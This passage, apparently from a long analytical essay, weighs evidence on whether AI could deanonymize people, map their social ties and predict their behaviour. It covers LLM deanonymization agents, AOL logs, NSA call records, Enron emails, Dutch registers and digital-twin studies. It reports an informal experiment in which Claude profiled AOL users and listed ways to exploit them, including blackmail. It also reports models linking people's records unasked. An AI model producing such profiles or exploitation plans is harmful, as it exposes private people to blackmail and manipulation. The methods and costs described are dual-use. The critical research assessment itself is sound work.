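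In the *reason* stage, a language model reads this shortlist and picks the most likely match, or none. A stronger model may then check the choice. The last stage, *calibrate*, gives each match a confidence score, and the user sets the minimum score for naming someone. A higher minimum produces fewer names, but a larger share of them are correct.

In one test, the researchers took 987 LinkedIn profiles and looked for the same people among about 89,000 users of Hacker News, a discussion site popular with programmers. They knew the correct matches because the 987 people had linked to LinkedIn from their Hacker News accounts. They removed the links, names and other direct identifiers before the test. At 99% precision, the system found 45.1% of the accounts, while the older method found 0.1%. Most of the gain came from the reasoning stage, since extraction and search alone found 4.4%. A manipulator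 interested in Ana's brother would search in this direction, from a known name to a hidden account.

A separate test supplied no list of candidates. An agent with web search received an anonymized summary of a Hacker News user and had to name the person. It named 226 of 338 people correctly (67% recall) and 25 wrongly, and mostly abstained on the rest. Its precision was 90% (226 of 251). Each profile cost between $1 and $4. Lermen and colleagues say the same work could take a human investigator hours.

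### Why real anonymity is harder to break

People who link their accounts to LinkedIn aren't trying to hide, so they probably wrote more freely about their work than someone with a secret would. Lermen and colleagues also left employers, universities and hobbies in the summaries, and they acknowledge that such profiles are much easier to identify than most pseudonymous accounts.

Their results on Reddit were weaker. The agent named only 9 of 36 people who had posted about software careers, often in generic comments. In another test, the system tried to match people's comments in a large film forum to their comments in smaller ones, using only their opinions of films. At 99% precision, meaning that 99% of its matches were correct, it found 2.8% of the people. At 90% precision, it found 3.1% of those who had mentioned just one film in both places and 48.1% of those who had mentioned ten or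 more. Someone who posts little under each name is therefore much harder to match.

A gap in time gives less protection. When the researchers split 5,000 Reddit users' histories in two and discarded a year of comments in between, the system matched the two halves for about a third of the users at 99% precision, from a pool of 10,000. This suggests that opening a new account often won't hide someone who keeps discussing the same things, though people may change their behavior more on an account they mean to keep secret.

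Larger pools make matching harder. In the LinkedIn test, recall at 90% precision fell from 68% with 1,000 candidates to 55% with 89,000. The researchers fitted a line to these results, which gives 45% for a million candidates and 27% for 100 million. Extending the line to eight billion gives about 10%, but eight billion is far beyond the range of the data.

The LinkedIn test also guaranteed that everyone had an account in the pool. A real searcher doesn't know whether Ben posts on Hacker News at all, and if he doesn't, any match is wrong. Lermen and colleagues give a formula for this:

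precision = π*T* / (π*T* + π*F* + (1 − π)*A*)

π is the share of the people searched for who really are in the pool. Of those people, the system matches a share *T* correctly and a share *F* wrongly. *A* is the share of the absent people whom it matches to someone anyway. Suppose *T* is 50% and the two error rates are 5%. If everyone is in the pool, precision is 91%. If only one person in a hundred is, precision falls to 9%, because the system now makes most of its matches for people who aren't there. A stricter threshold can restore the precision, but only by lowering recall.

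The paper reports that a simpler version of the system, without the final ranking of matches, reached about 9% recall at 90% precision when only one person in 10,000 had a match. This seems too optimistic. By the paper's own formula, that precision requires the system to wrongly match at most about one in a million of the people who have no match, and the test included only about 5,000 such people. Even if the system made no errors on them, its true error rate could plausibly be as high as six in 10,000, which would put precision below 2%.

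### Interviews with the names removed

Anthropic has published 1,250 interviews, with names removed, in which people describe how they use AI at work. These participants had some reason to expect anonymity. Lermen and colleagues used an agent to try to identify 33 scientists who had talked about their past research in the interviews, and judged that it had named nine correctly.

In *AgentDoxx*, Wen and Li (2026) searched the whole collection and found 43 matches, or 3.4%. They counted a match if the system named the same person in at least three of up to four runs. A system can make the same mistake three times, so repetition doesn't prove a match, and neither team had a list of the real names to check against. Wen and Li also used a small model, so a stronger one might find more. Even so, 3.4% is probably a better guide to how exposed ordinary professionals are than nine scientists out of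 33.

Wen and Li then tested systems against known answers by generating 822 artificial interviews from facts about real people who had introduced themselves on Reddit and linked to their own web pages. The five best systems identified the person in 47.0% to 48.3% of the interviews. For six of the stronger systems, answers labeled highly confident were right 89% to 97% of the time. Three models identified 15% to 28% without web search, from what they had learned in training. Anyone can download these three and run them privately, so a company's refusal rules may not stop a determined user.

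The sample is mostly journalists, film-makers, company founders and other people with public careers, and Wen and Li warn against treating it as representative of the population. Results also varied a lot by occupation. Across all the systems, 90% of confident answers about professors were right, compared with 48% of those about actors.

A precision figure from easy profiles doesn't carry over to people who are hard to find. Lermen and colleagues expect a careful system to make wrong guesses at about the same rate on harder profiles, and conclude that its guesses would still usually be right. Wrong guesses were about equally common for both groups in the new data, at roughly six confident wrong names per hundred interviews with professors or actors. But the systems correctly named about 51% of professors and only 6% of actors, so for actors the wrong names were about as common as the right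 ones.

### The AOL search logs

In August 2006 the internet company AOL released over 20 million web searches, made by about 650,000 users over three months, for researchers to study. It had replaced usernames with numbers. AOL withdrew the file within days, but people had already copied it, and it is still available.

Reporters identified one of the AOL searchers almost at once. Barbaro and Zeller (2006), in *A Face Is Exposed for AOL Searcher No. 4417749*, described how her identity became clearer with each search. According to a passage from their article in the blog post *AOL Releases Massive Amount of Search Data* (2006), she often looked up her friends' medical problems. Anyone who read the log as her own medical history would have thought she had illnesses that she didn't have.

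In an informal experiment in 2026, a Claude user had the model read the same logs. The experimenter chose only people with many searches, gave Claude the searches of five to ten people at a time, and asked for a fairly detailed summary of each person. The profiles covered topics such as location, religion, marriage and health. At least one also listed ways to exploit the person, including blackmail. The experimenter used no special software and didn't read the logs until Claude had finished.

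This shows that such profiling now takes little effort, but it is weak evidence that the profiles are accurate, because nobody checked them against the facts about these people. Claude also tended to attribute all the searches on an account to one person, when a whole family may have shared it. In one case it inferred an inner conflict from a set of religious searches and a set of sexual ones, and a reader objected that many people live happily with both interests.

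Claude had very likely seen the logs in training too. The experimenter replied that Claude recognised only the most famous users and quoted the others' searches correctly. The correct quotations show that Claude had read the file, but its conclusions could still be wrong. The experiment also left out the second step, which is to put a name to a numbered user's detailed profile.

Ko and colleagues did look for names. They removed logs in which people had searched for themselves, then picked 40 histories in which the same places, jobs or interests kept coming up. An agent with web search proposed names for some of them, and the researchers found public evidence supporting ten. Because they chose promising histories and had no record of the users' real names to check against, this result isn't a success rate for the AOL logs as a whole. They also tried 30 ChatGPT conversations, which together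 led to one person. They could confirm that name because the conversations came from a group of at most 12 possible users.

Another experiment tested whether a model would link records without being asked. Each model received an ordinary business question and two ten-row tables with exactly one person in common. Claude 4.5 picked out the shared person in 14 to 16 of every 20 tasks, and GPT-5 in at most five. Such small tables made the match easy, but the result means that models can link records as a side effect of other work.

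### Eight billion profiles and a million names

At $1 to $4 each, profiles of eight billion people would cost $8 billion to $32 billion. A large state or company could afford that, but the figure is not a real estimate of what the whole scenario would cost.

The total covers only a search that starts from a finished summary, so it leaves out obtaining the records, mapping the ties and influencing anyone. It also assumes one suitable account per person, but more than two billion people don't use the internet, many others have never posted much under a username, and some have several accounts. The price includes failed searches, so each correct name works out at about $1.50 to $6 for the 338 Hacker News users and would be $4 to $16 for the Reddit career posters. A bulk system might cost less per profile than an agent, so the total could be too high or too low.

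The price matters more to small groups. Trying to identify the people behind 500 accounts would cost at most $2,000, which a warehouse company or a criminal gang could easily afford.

Errors are a bigger obstacle for a user who wants to identify everyone. If a system names a million people at 90% precision, 100,000 of the names are wrong. At 99% precision, 10,000 are wrong, and the system finds fewer of the people it was looking for. The user can't tell from the output which names are wrong. The errors also carry over into the map of social ties. If two accounts often interact and each identification has a 90% chance of being right, the chance that both are right is 81%, assuming the errors are independent.

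If 90% of the names were correct, a blackmailer who wrote to all one million people would threaten 100,000 of them with someone else's secret, and some would surely go to the police. A manipulator with a single target can check the name by hand before acting, so 90% may be good enough.

### What protects a writer

The usual way to anonymise a text is to mask names, places and organisations. Wen and Li compared this with other defences on 143 of their artificial interviews, each of which at least one system had already solved. The table gives the average success of 12 systems.

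| Defence | Interviews identified |
|---|---|
| None | 75.1% |
| Mask names, places and organisations | 62.0% |
| Mask them and paraphrase the text | 45.9% |
| Replace telling details with false ones | 34.2% |
| Instruct the model not to identify anyone | 21.6% |

Averages understate the risk, because an attacker can try several systems. After masking, 85.3% of the interviews were still identified by at least one system. A job, a project and a span of years can together identify one person without a name. False details prevented every system from identifying 44 of the 143 interviews, but some models detected the contradictions and treated them as transcription errors. False details would also make an interview less useful for honest research.

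The instruction had the largest effect, but it protects people only from users who are willing to include it. It also didn't stop models from searching. In 37% of the cases where a model gave no name, the name had already appeared in its search results. Ko and colleagues found that a similar instruction almost eliminated linking in their table tests but interfered somewhat with legitimate work. When the task named a particular target, Claude 4.5's completion rate fell from 99% to 45%.

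Websites can limit bulk downloads, and AI companies can watch for users who try to unmask people. Lermen and colleagues doubt that the companies would catch much, since each stage of their system looks like ordinary summarising, searching or ranking. Limits on downloads also don't protect comments that are already in circulation.

Writing style can identify people even when they reveal no facts about themselves. The journalist Kelsey Piper found that Claude Opus 4.7 could reliably recognise her as the author of unpublished text, though few people have published as much for a model to learn from. Some writers disguise their style by translating a text into another language and back. *Reproduction and Replication of an Adversarial Stylometry Experiment* (2026), which retested such defences, warns that an online translation service may leak metadata about its users.

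## Mapping ties from call records and email archives

A manipulator who has identified the people in a set of records still has to work out who matters to whom. The best-documented attempt to collect the data needed for this is the US government's bulk collection of domestic call records, which human analysts ran with ordinary database software. AI matters more for archives of text, such as emails.

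### The US call-record programme

After the attacks of 11 September 2001, President George W. Bush authorised the NSA to collect phone metadata in bulk. From 2006, a secret court approved the collection under Section 215 of the Patriot Act, which let the FBI obtain business records relevant to an investigation. The public learned of the collection in June 2013, when *The Guardian* published documents from Edward Snowden, an NSA contractor.

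The fullest description of the NSA's collection of call records is the *Report on the Telephone Records Program Conducted under Section 215* (2014) by the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board, an independent agency that reviews counterterrorism programmes. Each record held the two phone numbers and the date, time and length of the call, but not names or what the callers said. Phone companies sent new records every day, after removing mobile phones' locations, and the NSA kept the records for up to five years. According to officials, the agency received less than 30% of the country's call records, because most of its data came from landlines.

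An analyst began with a "seed", a phone number that one of 22 designated officials reasonably suspected of a link to terrorism. The software found every number that had been in contact with the seed (one hop), those numbers' contacts (two hops), and their contacts in turn (three hops). It also showed when the calls took place and how long they lasted. From late 2012 the court also allowed an automated process to copy all records within three hops of any approved seed into a separate store. Analysts could search this store for any valid foreign-intelligence purpose, without first showing that the number they typed in had a link to terrorism.

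President Obama announced a limit of two hops in January 2014. This probably changed little, since PBS reports that a presidential review board had found a third hop in only "a very few instances". The USA FREEDOM Act of 2015 then ended bulk collection. Phone companies kept the records, and the NSA needed a court order to get those within two hops of a particular number. Even so, it received over 500 million records in 2017 from orders covering 40 targets. In 2018 it deleted everything it had gathered under the new system, because companies had sent it records it had no right to. It ended the programme in early 2019, and the legal authority lapsed in March 2020.

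### How many people two or three hops reach

If everyone has *d* contacts, the number of people who are *k* hops away is at most about

*N* = *d*ᵏ

In the oversight board's example, each phone number has 75 contacts, so two hops reach 75² = 5,625 numbers and three hops reach 75³ = 421,875.

Shared contacts reduce these figures. Ben and Chloe probably have friends in common, and the formula counts each shared friend twice. If 40% of the contacts at every hop after the first are already on the list, each person adds 45 new numbers instead of 75. Two hops then reach 75 × 45 = 3,375 people, and three reach about 152,000, a little over a third of the simple estimate.

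Uneven numbers of contacts, by contrast, increase the reach. Suppose half of all phones have 25 contacts and half have 125, so the average is still 75. A phone with 125 contacts appears in five times as many call logs as one with 25, so an analyst who follows ties will mostly arrive at the busier phones. The average contact then has (25² + 125²) / (25 + 125), or about 108, contacts of its own. Two hops reach about 8,100 numbers on average, before subtracting overlap.

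A few phone numbers have millions of contacts. *MetaPhone*, a 2013 post by Mutchler and Jonathan Mayer, analysed phone data from several hundred volunteers. Only one pair had called each other, but over 90% were connected in a single graph because they had been in contact with the same voicemail systems, Skype lines and telemarketers. T-Mobile's voicemail number linked 17.5% of the volunteers, and T-Mobile had more than 45 million US subscribers. If a suspect had ever checked their voicemail, everyone else who used the same number was two hops away.

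Such links are socially meaningless. NSA technicians were allowed to remove "high-volume" numbers, so the reach of a search depended on how thoroughly they did it, which is one reason estimates differ so much. Stanford News (2016) gives about 25,000 people for a single seed under the two-hop rules. A summary by SADO, Michigan's public defenders for appeals, gives the same figure for 18 months of records, and puts the earlier reach at tens of millions. The oversight board multiplied its 420,000 by the roughly 300 seeds that analysts used in 2012, and concluded that the separate store would hold records on over 120 million numbers. That assumes the seeds had no contacts in common, which is unlikely for people suspected of belonging to the same few organisations.

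Partial access can expose much of a network. *Detrimental network effects in privacy* analyzed a month of calls and texts among 1.4 million people. An observer who started from 1% of those people and collected records under a two-hop rule could see up to 46% of all the communications.

### Storing everyone's ties

A graph of the whole world would be surprisingly small. The anthropologist Robin Dunbar proposed that a person can maintain about 150 stable relationships. With 8 billion people and two people per tie, that makes

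8 billion × 150 / 2 = 600 billion ties

Five bytes are enough to give each person a unique number, so a list of pairs takes 10 bytes per tie, or 6 terabytes in total. An entry that also records the type of tie, its strength and the date of last contact should fit easily in 32 bytes, which brings the total to about 19 terabytes. The largest hard drives on sale hold more than that. Even a page of notes on every tie, at 2,000 bytes a page, would take 1,200 terabytes, a modest amount for a data centre.

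So storage isn't the obstacle. The difficulty is in knowing which 600 billion pairs to write down, and what to write about them.

### What investigators gained

After the leak, officials cited 12 counterterrorism cases in which the call records had been useful. The Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board went through all of them, with access to classified material. In seven cases the records added or confirmed details about suspects or plots the government already knew of. In five they indicated that a foreign suspect or plot had no US connection, which saved investigators some work. (A case could count under more than one heading.)

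The call records arguably helped to identify an unknown suspect only once. That suspect, Basaaly Moalin of San Diego, had sent money to al-Shabaab, a Somali armed group, and the FBI had investigated him some years earlier. In the 2009 plot to bomb the New York subway, intercepted emails led the FBI to the plotter, Najibullah Zazi. The call records later supplied a phone number for one of his accomplices, whom the FBI already knew about.

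The board concluded that the programme had "minimal value" against terrorism. It found no case in which the programme made a concrete difference to the outcome of an investigation. Two of the five members dissented from the recommendation to end the programme, partly because they thought it might still stop an attack, even though it hadn't yet done so.

This is fairly good evidence that a bigger map doesn't produce insight by itself, but weaker evidence that the map would be useless to a manipulator. The bulk records added little largely because the FBI could ask a phone company for one suspect's calls, and a private company or an AI acting for itself has no such power. A manipulator also has an easier task than a counterterrorism analyst, who must find an unknown plotter among hundreds of thousands of numbers. Someone interested in Ana already knows her name and mainly wants to find the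 people one or two hops from her. The board warned that officials might one day use such records to "harass, blackmail, or intimidate" people, though it saw no sign that the NSA had done so.

### What call records reveal without content

Officials often defended the programme by saying that it collected only metadata. Mayer, Mutchler and Mitchell (2016), in *Evaluating the privacy properties of telephone metadata*, tested how much such metadata reveals. They collected records of 251,788 calls and 1,234,231 text messages from 823 volunteers who installed an app on their phones. They used the volunteers' Facebook profiles to check some of their inferences.

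Many phone numbers belong to organisations with an obvious purpose, so a few calls can be enough to guess what is happening in someone's life. MindBlog (2016) lists some of the researchers' inferences: a relapse of multiple sclerosis, a heart-rhythm problem, an interest in buying a rifle, a plan to grow marijuana, and an abortion. The researchers confirmed the heart condition and the rifle from public sources but decided not to ask the other volunteers about such sensitive matters, so the other inferences remain plausible guesses. They called their dataset "small and unrepresentative" (quoted in Boing Boing, 2016). The examples show that such inferences are possible for some people, but not how common they would be across the population.

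Leaving names out of the phone records gave people little protection. The privacy blogger Dissent (2013) reported in *MetaPhone* that the Stanford team looked up 5,000 of the phone numbers in three free online directories and matched 27.1% of them. Two of the directories mainly list businesses, so the share of private individuals identified was probably lower. But paid services cover many of the remaining numbers.

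The pattern of someone's ties can identify them. In *Interaction data are identifiable even across long periods of time*, an AI system learned what each person's network looked like in one period, then looked for the same people in later records with the identifiers changed. Using the ties within two hops of each person, it recognised 52% of more than 40,000 phone users, and 24% after a gap of 20 weeks. If Ben got a new phone and number but kept ringing Chloe after midnight and his sister on Sundays, those calls might soon identify him.

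### Contact and closeness

A call to a medical hotline is easier to interpret than a call between two private people, who might be talking for any number of reasons, because the hotline has only one purpose. To interpret a tie between two private people, an analyst needs further clues, such as what time of day they call and whether they also meet.

Nathan Eagle, Alex Pentland and David Lazer (2009) gave phones to 94 students and staff at MIT and recorded their calls, and which other phones were nearby, for nine months. They compared the data with the participants' own accounts of who their friends were. Being near a colleague off campus on a Saturday night was a much better sign of friendship than being near them on a weekday. The researchers reported that they could infer 95% of the friendships from behaviour alone. However, the participants all belonged to one small community, and the method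 depended heavily on physical proximity, which ordinary call records don't contain. The Century Foundation's *What Metadata Reveals About You* reports that two weeks of metadata from the Stanford volunteers were enough to predict whether someone was in a romantic relationship.

Calls and texts alone did worse in a study by Jason Wiese and colleagues (2015), who collected the phone logs of 36 people and asked them how close they felt to their contacts. Frequent or long calls usually indicated a close tie. But the researchers made many errors when they used the logs to separate strong ties from weak ones, because participants had little recorded contact with some of the people they felt closest to.

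Call records can misrepresent how close people are for ordinary reasons. People who live together rarely need to phone each other, and old friends may go months without speaking. Others use an app whose calls and messages the phone company can't see. Ana and Ben might have lunch every week but only text each other "running late". If Ana has a toothache and calls her dentist's office more often than her brother that month, a ranking by number of calls would put the receptionist above him.

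These errors matter more for some uses of a log than for others. A log is quite reliable for finding some of the people close to Ana, which may be all a manipulator needs. It is much less reliable for showing that nobody else is close to her, which matters if the plan depends on her not hearing a second opinion. Official family records would fill part of this gap by showing that Ben is her brother, but they wouldn't show whether the two get on.

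### The Enron emails

The content of messages can settle some of these questions. The best-known test material is the email archive of Enron, a US energy company that collapsed in 2001. The federal energy regulator published the emails during its investigation of the company. The version most researchers use contains about half a million messages from the mailboxes of roughly 150 employees, many of them senior.

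Rank is the easiest thing to check, because researchers can compare their guesses with Enron's reporting lines. Apoorv Agarwal and colleagues (2012) compiled a hierarchy covering 1,518 employees and tried to predict which of two people ranked higher. They ignored the content of the emails and chose whoever had exchanged emails with more people, which was right for about 84% of the pairs. This figure may overstate the method's accuracy, because the archive holds the full mailboxes of many senior staff but only scattered messages from most of the others.

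The wording of emails also gives clues to rank. Eric Gilbert (2012) found that "thought you would" suggests the recipient outranks the sender, while "let's discuss" suggests the opposite. A classifier that used such phrases was right about 70% of the time. This helps in interpreting a single exchange, but it works only for people who wrote to each other, and most pairs of Enron employees never did. Agarwal and colleagues calculated that even a perfect system limited to pairs who had written to each other would do worse across the whole company than their simple count.

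Content seems to help more in working out what people do and how they feel about each other. Andrew McCallum and colleagues found that combining the topics of Enron's emails with who sent them to whom grouped employees by role better than using the network of contacts alone. Two lawyers in different departments might never email each other or share any contacts, but they write about similar things to similar kinds of people. The team judged these groupings largely by inspecting examples, so there is no accuracy figure comparable to the 84% for rank.

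Closeness is even harder to infer. Kelly Peterson and colleagues (2011) found that Enron employees wrote less formally in personal messages than in business ones, and more formally to people who ranked above them. Tone is therefore a reasonable clue to friendship. But the Enron archive doesn't record who was friends with whom, so nobody can say how often a guess based on tone would be right.

### Language models that extract relationships

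The Enron researchers mostly counted words and contacts. A language model can infer from a message such as "don't tell your sister about the loan" that the recipient has a sister, owes money and is hiding it from her. Recent tests suggest that models draw such inferences well from single passages but less reliably when assembling a whole network.

Zhao, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Symbolic Thought*, tested OpenAI's GPT-4.1 on 19 texts, including histories, news reports, biographies and fiction, that contained 1,398 relationships between people. The model identified the people fairly well, with 77% precision and 83% recall. It did much worse at working out how they were related. Only 30.9% of the relationships it proposed were correct (precision), and it found 36.4% of the real ones (recall).

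The team then added logical rules. For example, if Ana is Ben's sister, Ben must be Ana's brother and can't be her father. These rules raised precision to 35.1% and recall to 41.2%. People working with the tool found 86% to 91% of the relationships, compared with 57% to 67% for people working without it. However, the researchers built the answer key by merging the tool's answers with the human ones, which probably favoured the tool.

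Low recall is especially damaging when a model has to trace a chain of ties. If errors are independent, a model that finds 36.4% of ties would recover all three links from Ana to Dev about 5% of the time, compared with 73% for a model that finds 90% of ties.

*Can an LLM Induce a Graph?* (Yousuf, Khatri and colleagues, 2025) tested how well five models, including OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1, could find which people or things were connected in long texts padded with irrelevant descriptions. All five did worse as the texts grew longer and the connections more numerous, and asking them to reason step by step made little or no difference. Many tended to miss real connections rather than invent false ones. GPT-4.1 invented many false connections in the other test, probably because it had to name the exact relationship and not just detect that one existed.

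Both teams used models that developers have since replaced several times, so the scores are likely to be out of date. An email archive is also an easier case than a novel. The headers show who wrote to whom, so a program can collect all the messages between two people and ask a model to describe that one tie, without the model having to track the whole network. The model will still miss the friend who never writes, and it may mistake a joke or a polite lie for a sincere statement.

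Reading the messages would cost far more than storage. At a tenth of a cent per tie, which is optimistic for long correspondences, a model could read the messages and describe Ana's 150 ties for 15 cents, but describing all 600 billion would cost $600 million.

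## A complete map of ties in the Netherlands and what it predicts

Statistics Netherlands, the Dutch national statistics office, has used official registers to map the ties of a whole country, without reading anyone's messages or call logs. This is about as close as anyone has come to completing the third step, so it offers a good test of the fourth, predicting what people will do. Human organisations collected all the records and chose the questions, and used AI models only to make forecasts.

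### From registers to ties

According to *A Person Network of the Netherlands* (van der Laan, 2022), the network for 2018 covers all 17.3 million people in the population register and lists about 1.4 billion ties, most of them counted twice, once from each side. *Connectivity and Community Structure of Online and Register-based Social Networks* (2024) reports almost 800 million ties for a 2010 version.

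| Layer | Rule for a tie | Listed ties |
|---|---|---|
| Family | Parents and children, and relatives traced through them as far as cousins | 270 million |
| Household | Same household, mostly worked out from addresses, marriages and children | 41 million |
| Neighbours | Members of the ten nearest households within 50 metres | 353 million |
| Work | Same employer in the tax records, up to 100 colleagues each | 566 million |
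| School | Same school, course and year, as nearly as the records allow | 234 million |

The rules for identifying family ties are simple. Two people who share a parent are siblings, a parent's sibling is an aunt or uncle, and an aunt's child is a cousin. If Ana and Ben were Dutch, the office could connect them through their mother even if they never spoke.

The work layer involves more guessing. In a company with more than 101 employees, such as a supermarket chain, people don't all know each other, so the office links each person to the 100 colleagues who are geographically closest. These guesses account for about 490 million ties, a third of the whole network.

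### What the map leaves out

Van der Laan calls the network "a reservoir of potential contacts", since registers can't show whether two people ever talk. It leaves out friends and acquaintances from church or a sports club. It also doesn't record how people get on, so two sisters who speak every day have the same tie as two who no longer speak.

The office is also missing records of one or both parents for 27% of residents. These are mainly older people whose parents died before the digital register began in 1995 and immigrants whose parents live abroad. Without those records, the office can't derive siblings or cousins. *Embeddings of Nation-Level Social Networks* (2026) notes that the family layer also excludes in-laws and step-relatives.

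In the chain from Ana to Dev, the Dutch network would therefore include Ana's tie to her brother Ben and probably Chloe's tie to her colleague Dev. It would include Ben's friendship with Chloe, through which his secret could get out, only if they were also neighbours, colleagues or classmates.

Official ties may still cover more of people's social lives than this suggests. *Socio-economic Segregation in a Population-Scale Social Network* (2023) cites earlier research which found that these ties captured most of people's strong connections. Researchers have also compared the register network with Hyves, a Dutch social media site that once had 10 million members, and found a similar structure. However, they compared ties between municipalities, so both networks could show many links between Utrecht and Amersfoort but connect the same person to different people.

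### Who can use it, and who is not in it

Only vetted researchers at authorised institutions can use the Dutch registers. They work inside a secure remote system and can't export data about individuals. *CBS’ Person Network (PN) file* (Das, van der Laan and colleagues, 2023) describes how researchers get access to the network through this system. A warehouse company couldn't buy the file the way it might buy phone location data. But the state already holds the underlying registers, so a future government that wanted to use them differently would mainly need to change the law.

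Few countries could build such a map. *Population-Scale Network Embeddings Expose Educational Divides in Network Structure* (2025) points to similar networks for Denmark and Sweden. Together with the Netherlands, those countries have about 34 million inhabitants, or 0.4% of the world's population.

Other people have hardly any records. The International Telecommunication Union, a UN agency, estimated that about 2.2 billion people were offline in 2025. The World Bank estimates that roughly 800 million people have no official proof of identity. These groups overlap, and neither figure includes the many people who have a phone and an identity card but leave little other data. For this reason alone, the strong claim, that an AI could model everyone, fails for a large share of humanity. The weak claim is much less affected, because the officials and executives a manipulator would most want to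 influence are usually among the people with the most records.

### How well records predict a life

The Fragile Families Challenge was a contest to find out how well researchers could predict people's lives from good data. *Measuring the predictability of life outcomes with a scientific mass collaboration* (Salganik, Lundberg and colleagues, 2020) reports the results of 160 teams. The teams received survey data on children born in large US cities around 2000 and had to predict six outcomes at age 15, including school grades and whether the family had faced eviction.

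Lundberg, Brown-Weinstock and colleagues (2024), in *The origins of unpredictability in life outcome prediction tasks*, give the details for grades. The teams had 12,942 pieces of information about each child, collected between birth and age nine, and 2,121 children with known grades to learn from. The score was

R² = 1 − (squared error of the model) / (squared error of guessing the average for everyone)

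A perfect model scores 1, and a model that guesses the average scores 0. The best team scored 0.19, which means its typical error was only about 10% smaller than if it had guessed the average grade for every child (√0.81 = 0.9). Across the six outcomes, the best models were only slightly better than a simple benchmark. The size of the error depended much more on the family than on the technique.

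The problem may have been that the survey covered only a few thousand families. *Using Sequences of Life-events to Predict Human Lives* (Savcisens, Eliassi-Rad and colleagues, 2023) used Danish registers to train a model called life2vec on about 2.3 million people. It represented each life as a series of short "sentences", such as a month's salary in a certain job or a hospital visit with a certain diagnosis. The model learned which events tend to go together, much as a language model learns which words do.

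The researchers then had life2vec predict which adults, roughly between 30 and 55, would die in the four years after 2015. On a scale where 0 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect, it scored 0.41, about 11% better than the other methods. Death is a favourable case for prediction, though, because a hospital diagnosis often records the start of the illness that causes it. The model worked better for people with more health records. It also predicted answers to four personality questions better than random guessing, but clearly beat a simpler neural network on only two. The model's input was work and health data, so the study doesn't show whether a map of ties would help.

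The Dutch fertility contest did include the map. *Births are difficult to predict* (Sivak, Cantrell and colleagues, 2026) describes how 147 researchers tried to predict which residents aged 18 to 45 would have a child between 2021 and 2023. Some teams used registers on about 6 million people, with records going back to 1995. They could see, for instance, whether someone's sister had recently had a baby. Other teams used a detailed survey in which only 1,382 people had known outcomes.

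The contest scored models by F1, which combines precision and recall:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

The best register model had an F1 of 0.59, with 55% precision and 64% recall. The best survey model had an F1 of 0.76, with 91% precision and 66% recall. Both did about three times as well as a baseline that used only a few facts such as age, partner and existing children. Births were more common in the survey sample, which makes a high F1 easier to reach, but the register model still did no better than the survey model after the researchers adjusted for this. When they tested both models on the same people, the survey model made smaller errors.

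Much of the survey's advantage comes from asking people whether they intended to have a child, and when. A model using only those answers scored 0.64. Registers don't contain intentions, and when the researchers removed those answers from the survey data, nothing else in the survey made up for the loss. Private messages often contain intentions, so an archive that includes message content might do better than a register, though none of these contests tested that.

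### A good ranking that is wrong about individuals

These scores are easy to misread because a model can be useful for sorting a population but unreliable about any one person in it.

In a group of 1,000 people from the Dutch registers, of whom 150 go on to have a child, the best register model would correctly pick out 96 of the 150 and miss 54. It would also wrongly pick about 77 of the 850 who have no child. People it picks are more than eight times as likely to have a child as people it doesn't (55% against 6.5%), so the ranking contains a lot of information, but almost half of its positive predictions are wrong. Its overall accuracy is 87%, compared with 85% for predicting "no child" for everybody.

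The problem gets worse when the outcome is rare. Suppose a manipulator is looking for officials who would take a bribe, and 1% of 10,000 officials would. If a model finds the same 64% of these people and wrongly flags the same 9% of the others, it produces a list of 955 names:

- 64 officials who would take the bribe
- 891 who would not

An official on the list is about 17 times as likely to be corrupt as one who isn't on it, but 93% of the officials on the list are not corrupt. Corruption is hard to predict partly because it is rare, and several outcomes in the Fragile Families Challenge were rare too. Only 6% of the families in the training data had faced eviction, according to *The InterModel Vigorish (IMV) as a flexible and portable approach*, a paper on how to score such predictions. A model that never predicted an eviction would therefore have been right about 94% of those families.

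Whether this matters depends on the consequences of a mistake. An advertiser would gladly use a list of people who are 17 times as likely as others to buy something, since the 93% who don't buy it just ignore the advertisement. But a manipulator who has to stay hidden would be approaching 891 honest officials, any of whom might report the attempt.

### What friends' posts reveal

Someone who isn't on social media may still have friends who are. *Information flow reveals prediction limits in online social activity* (Bagrow, Liu and Mitchell, 2017) estimated how much those friends' posts reveal about that person. The researchers collected about 31 million posts from 927 Twitter users and the 15 accounts each user mentioned most.

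They measured how much uncertainty about a user's next word remains given earlier text. An uncertainty of *h* bits is equivalent to choosing among 2ʰ equally likely words. Given a user's own earlier posts, the uncertainty was typically about 6.6 bits, or 2⁶·⁶ ≈ 97 equally likely words, out of a vocabulary of about 5,000. Fano's inequality, a standard result in information theory, converts this into an upper limit of about 53% on how often any method could guess the next word correctly.

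Posts by eight or nine contacts were as informative as the user's own. Bagrow and colleagues then extrapolated the trend to more contacts and estimated that accuracy could reach at most about 61% using the contacts' posts alone and 64% using the user's posts as well. They therefore claim that a platform could keep about 95% of its potential accuracy about a person who deletes their account.

The control experiment makes this result less alarming. When the researchers replaced each user's contacts with strangers, the limit was still 51%, because people use common phrases and discuss the same news. Real ties added about ten percentage points. These figures are upper limits on how accurately a program could guess words, and no program in the study reached them. Guessing someone's words is also very different from learning facts about them. Chloe's posts might help a model predict how Ben writes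 about football without revealing that he is in debt.

The method also requires a list of each person's contacts, which the researchers had because each user had mentioned their contacts by name. For someone who has never had an account, a company would have to get that list elsewhere, such as from a call log, a family register or friends' uploaded address books. Even then, the method would not work for people whose friends are also offline.

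### Simulated individuals

A manipulator may care less about whether Ana will have a child than about how she would answer a particular argument. Since 2024, researchers have tested whether a language model can answer questions as a specific person would. They often call such a simulation a digital twin.

*AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion* (Park, Zou and colleagues, 2024) reports the most influential of these tests. An AI interviewed 1,052 Americans for about two hours each, covering their life stories and views on society. The participants also answered the General Social Survey, a standard questionnaire about attitudes and circumstances, and repeated it two weeks later. The model then predicted each person's survey answers from other information about them.

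The first version of the study reported a score of 85%. *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors* (Peng, Gui and colleagues, 2025) explains that this is the model's accuracy divided by the rate at which people gave the same answer twice, not the percentage of answers the model got right. Park and colleagues have since rerun the simulations with Claude Opus 5.5 and report the plain percentages.

| Source of the predicted answers | Correct |
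|---|---|
| Random guessing | 35% |
| The most common answer, for everyone | 59.3% |
| Model with demographics only | 60.4% |
| Model with the interview | 69.4% |
| Model with the interview and other survey answers | 72.8% |
| The participants themselves, two weeks later | 79.5% |

Giving everyone the most common answer would score 75% (59.3 / 79.5) on the same scale as the 85% figure, without any knowledge of the individual. A fairer measure is how far the model gets from that baseline towards the person's own consistency. It covers half the distance with the interview and two-thirds with the interview and survey together. These sources provide quite a lot of information about individuals, far more than demographics do.

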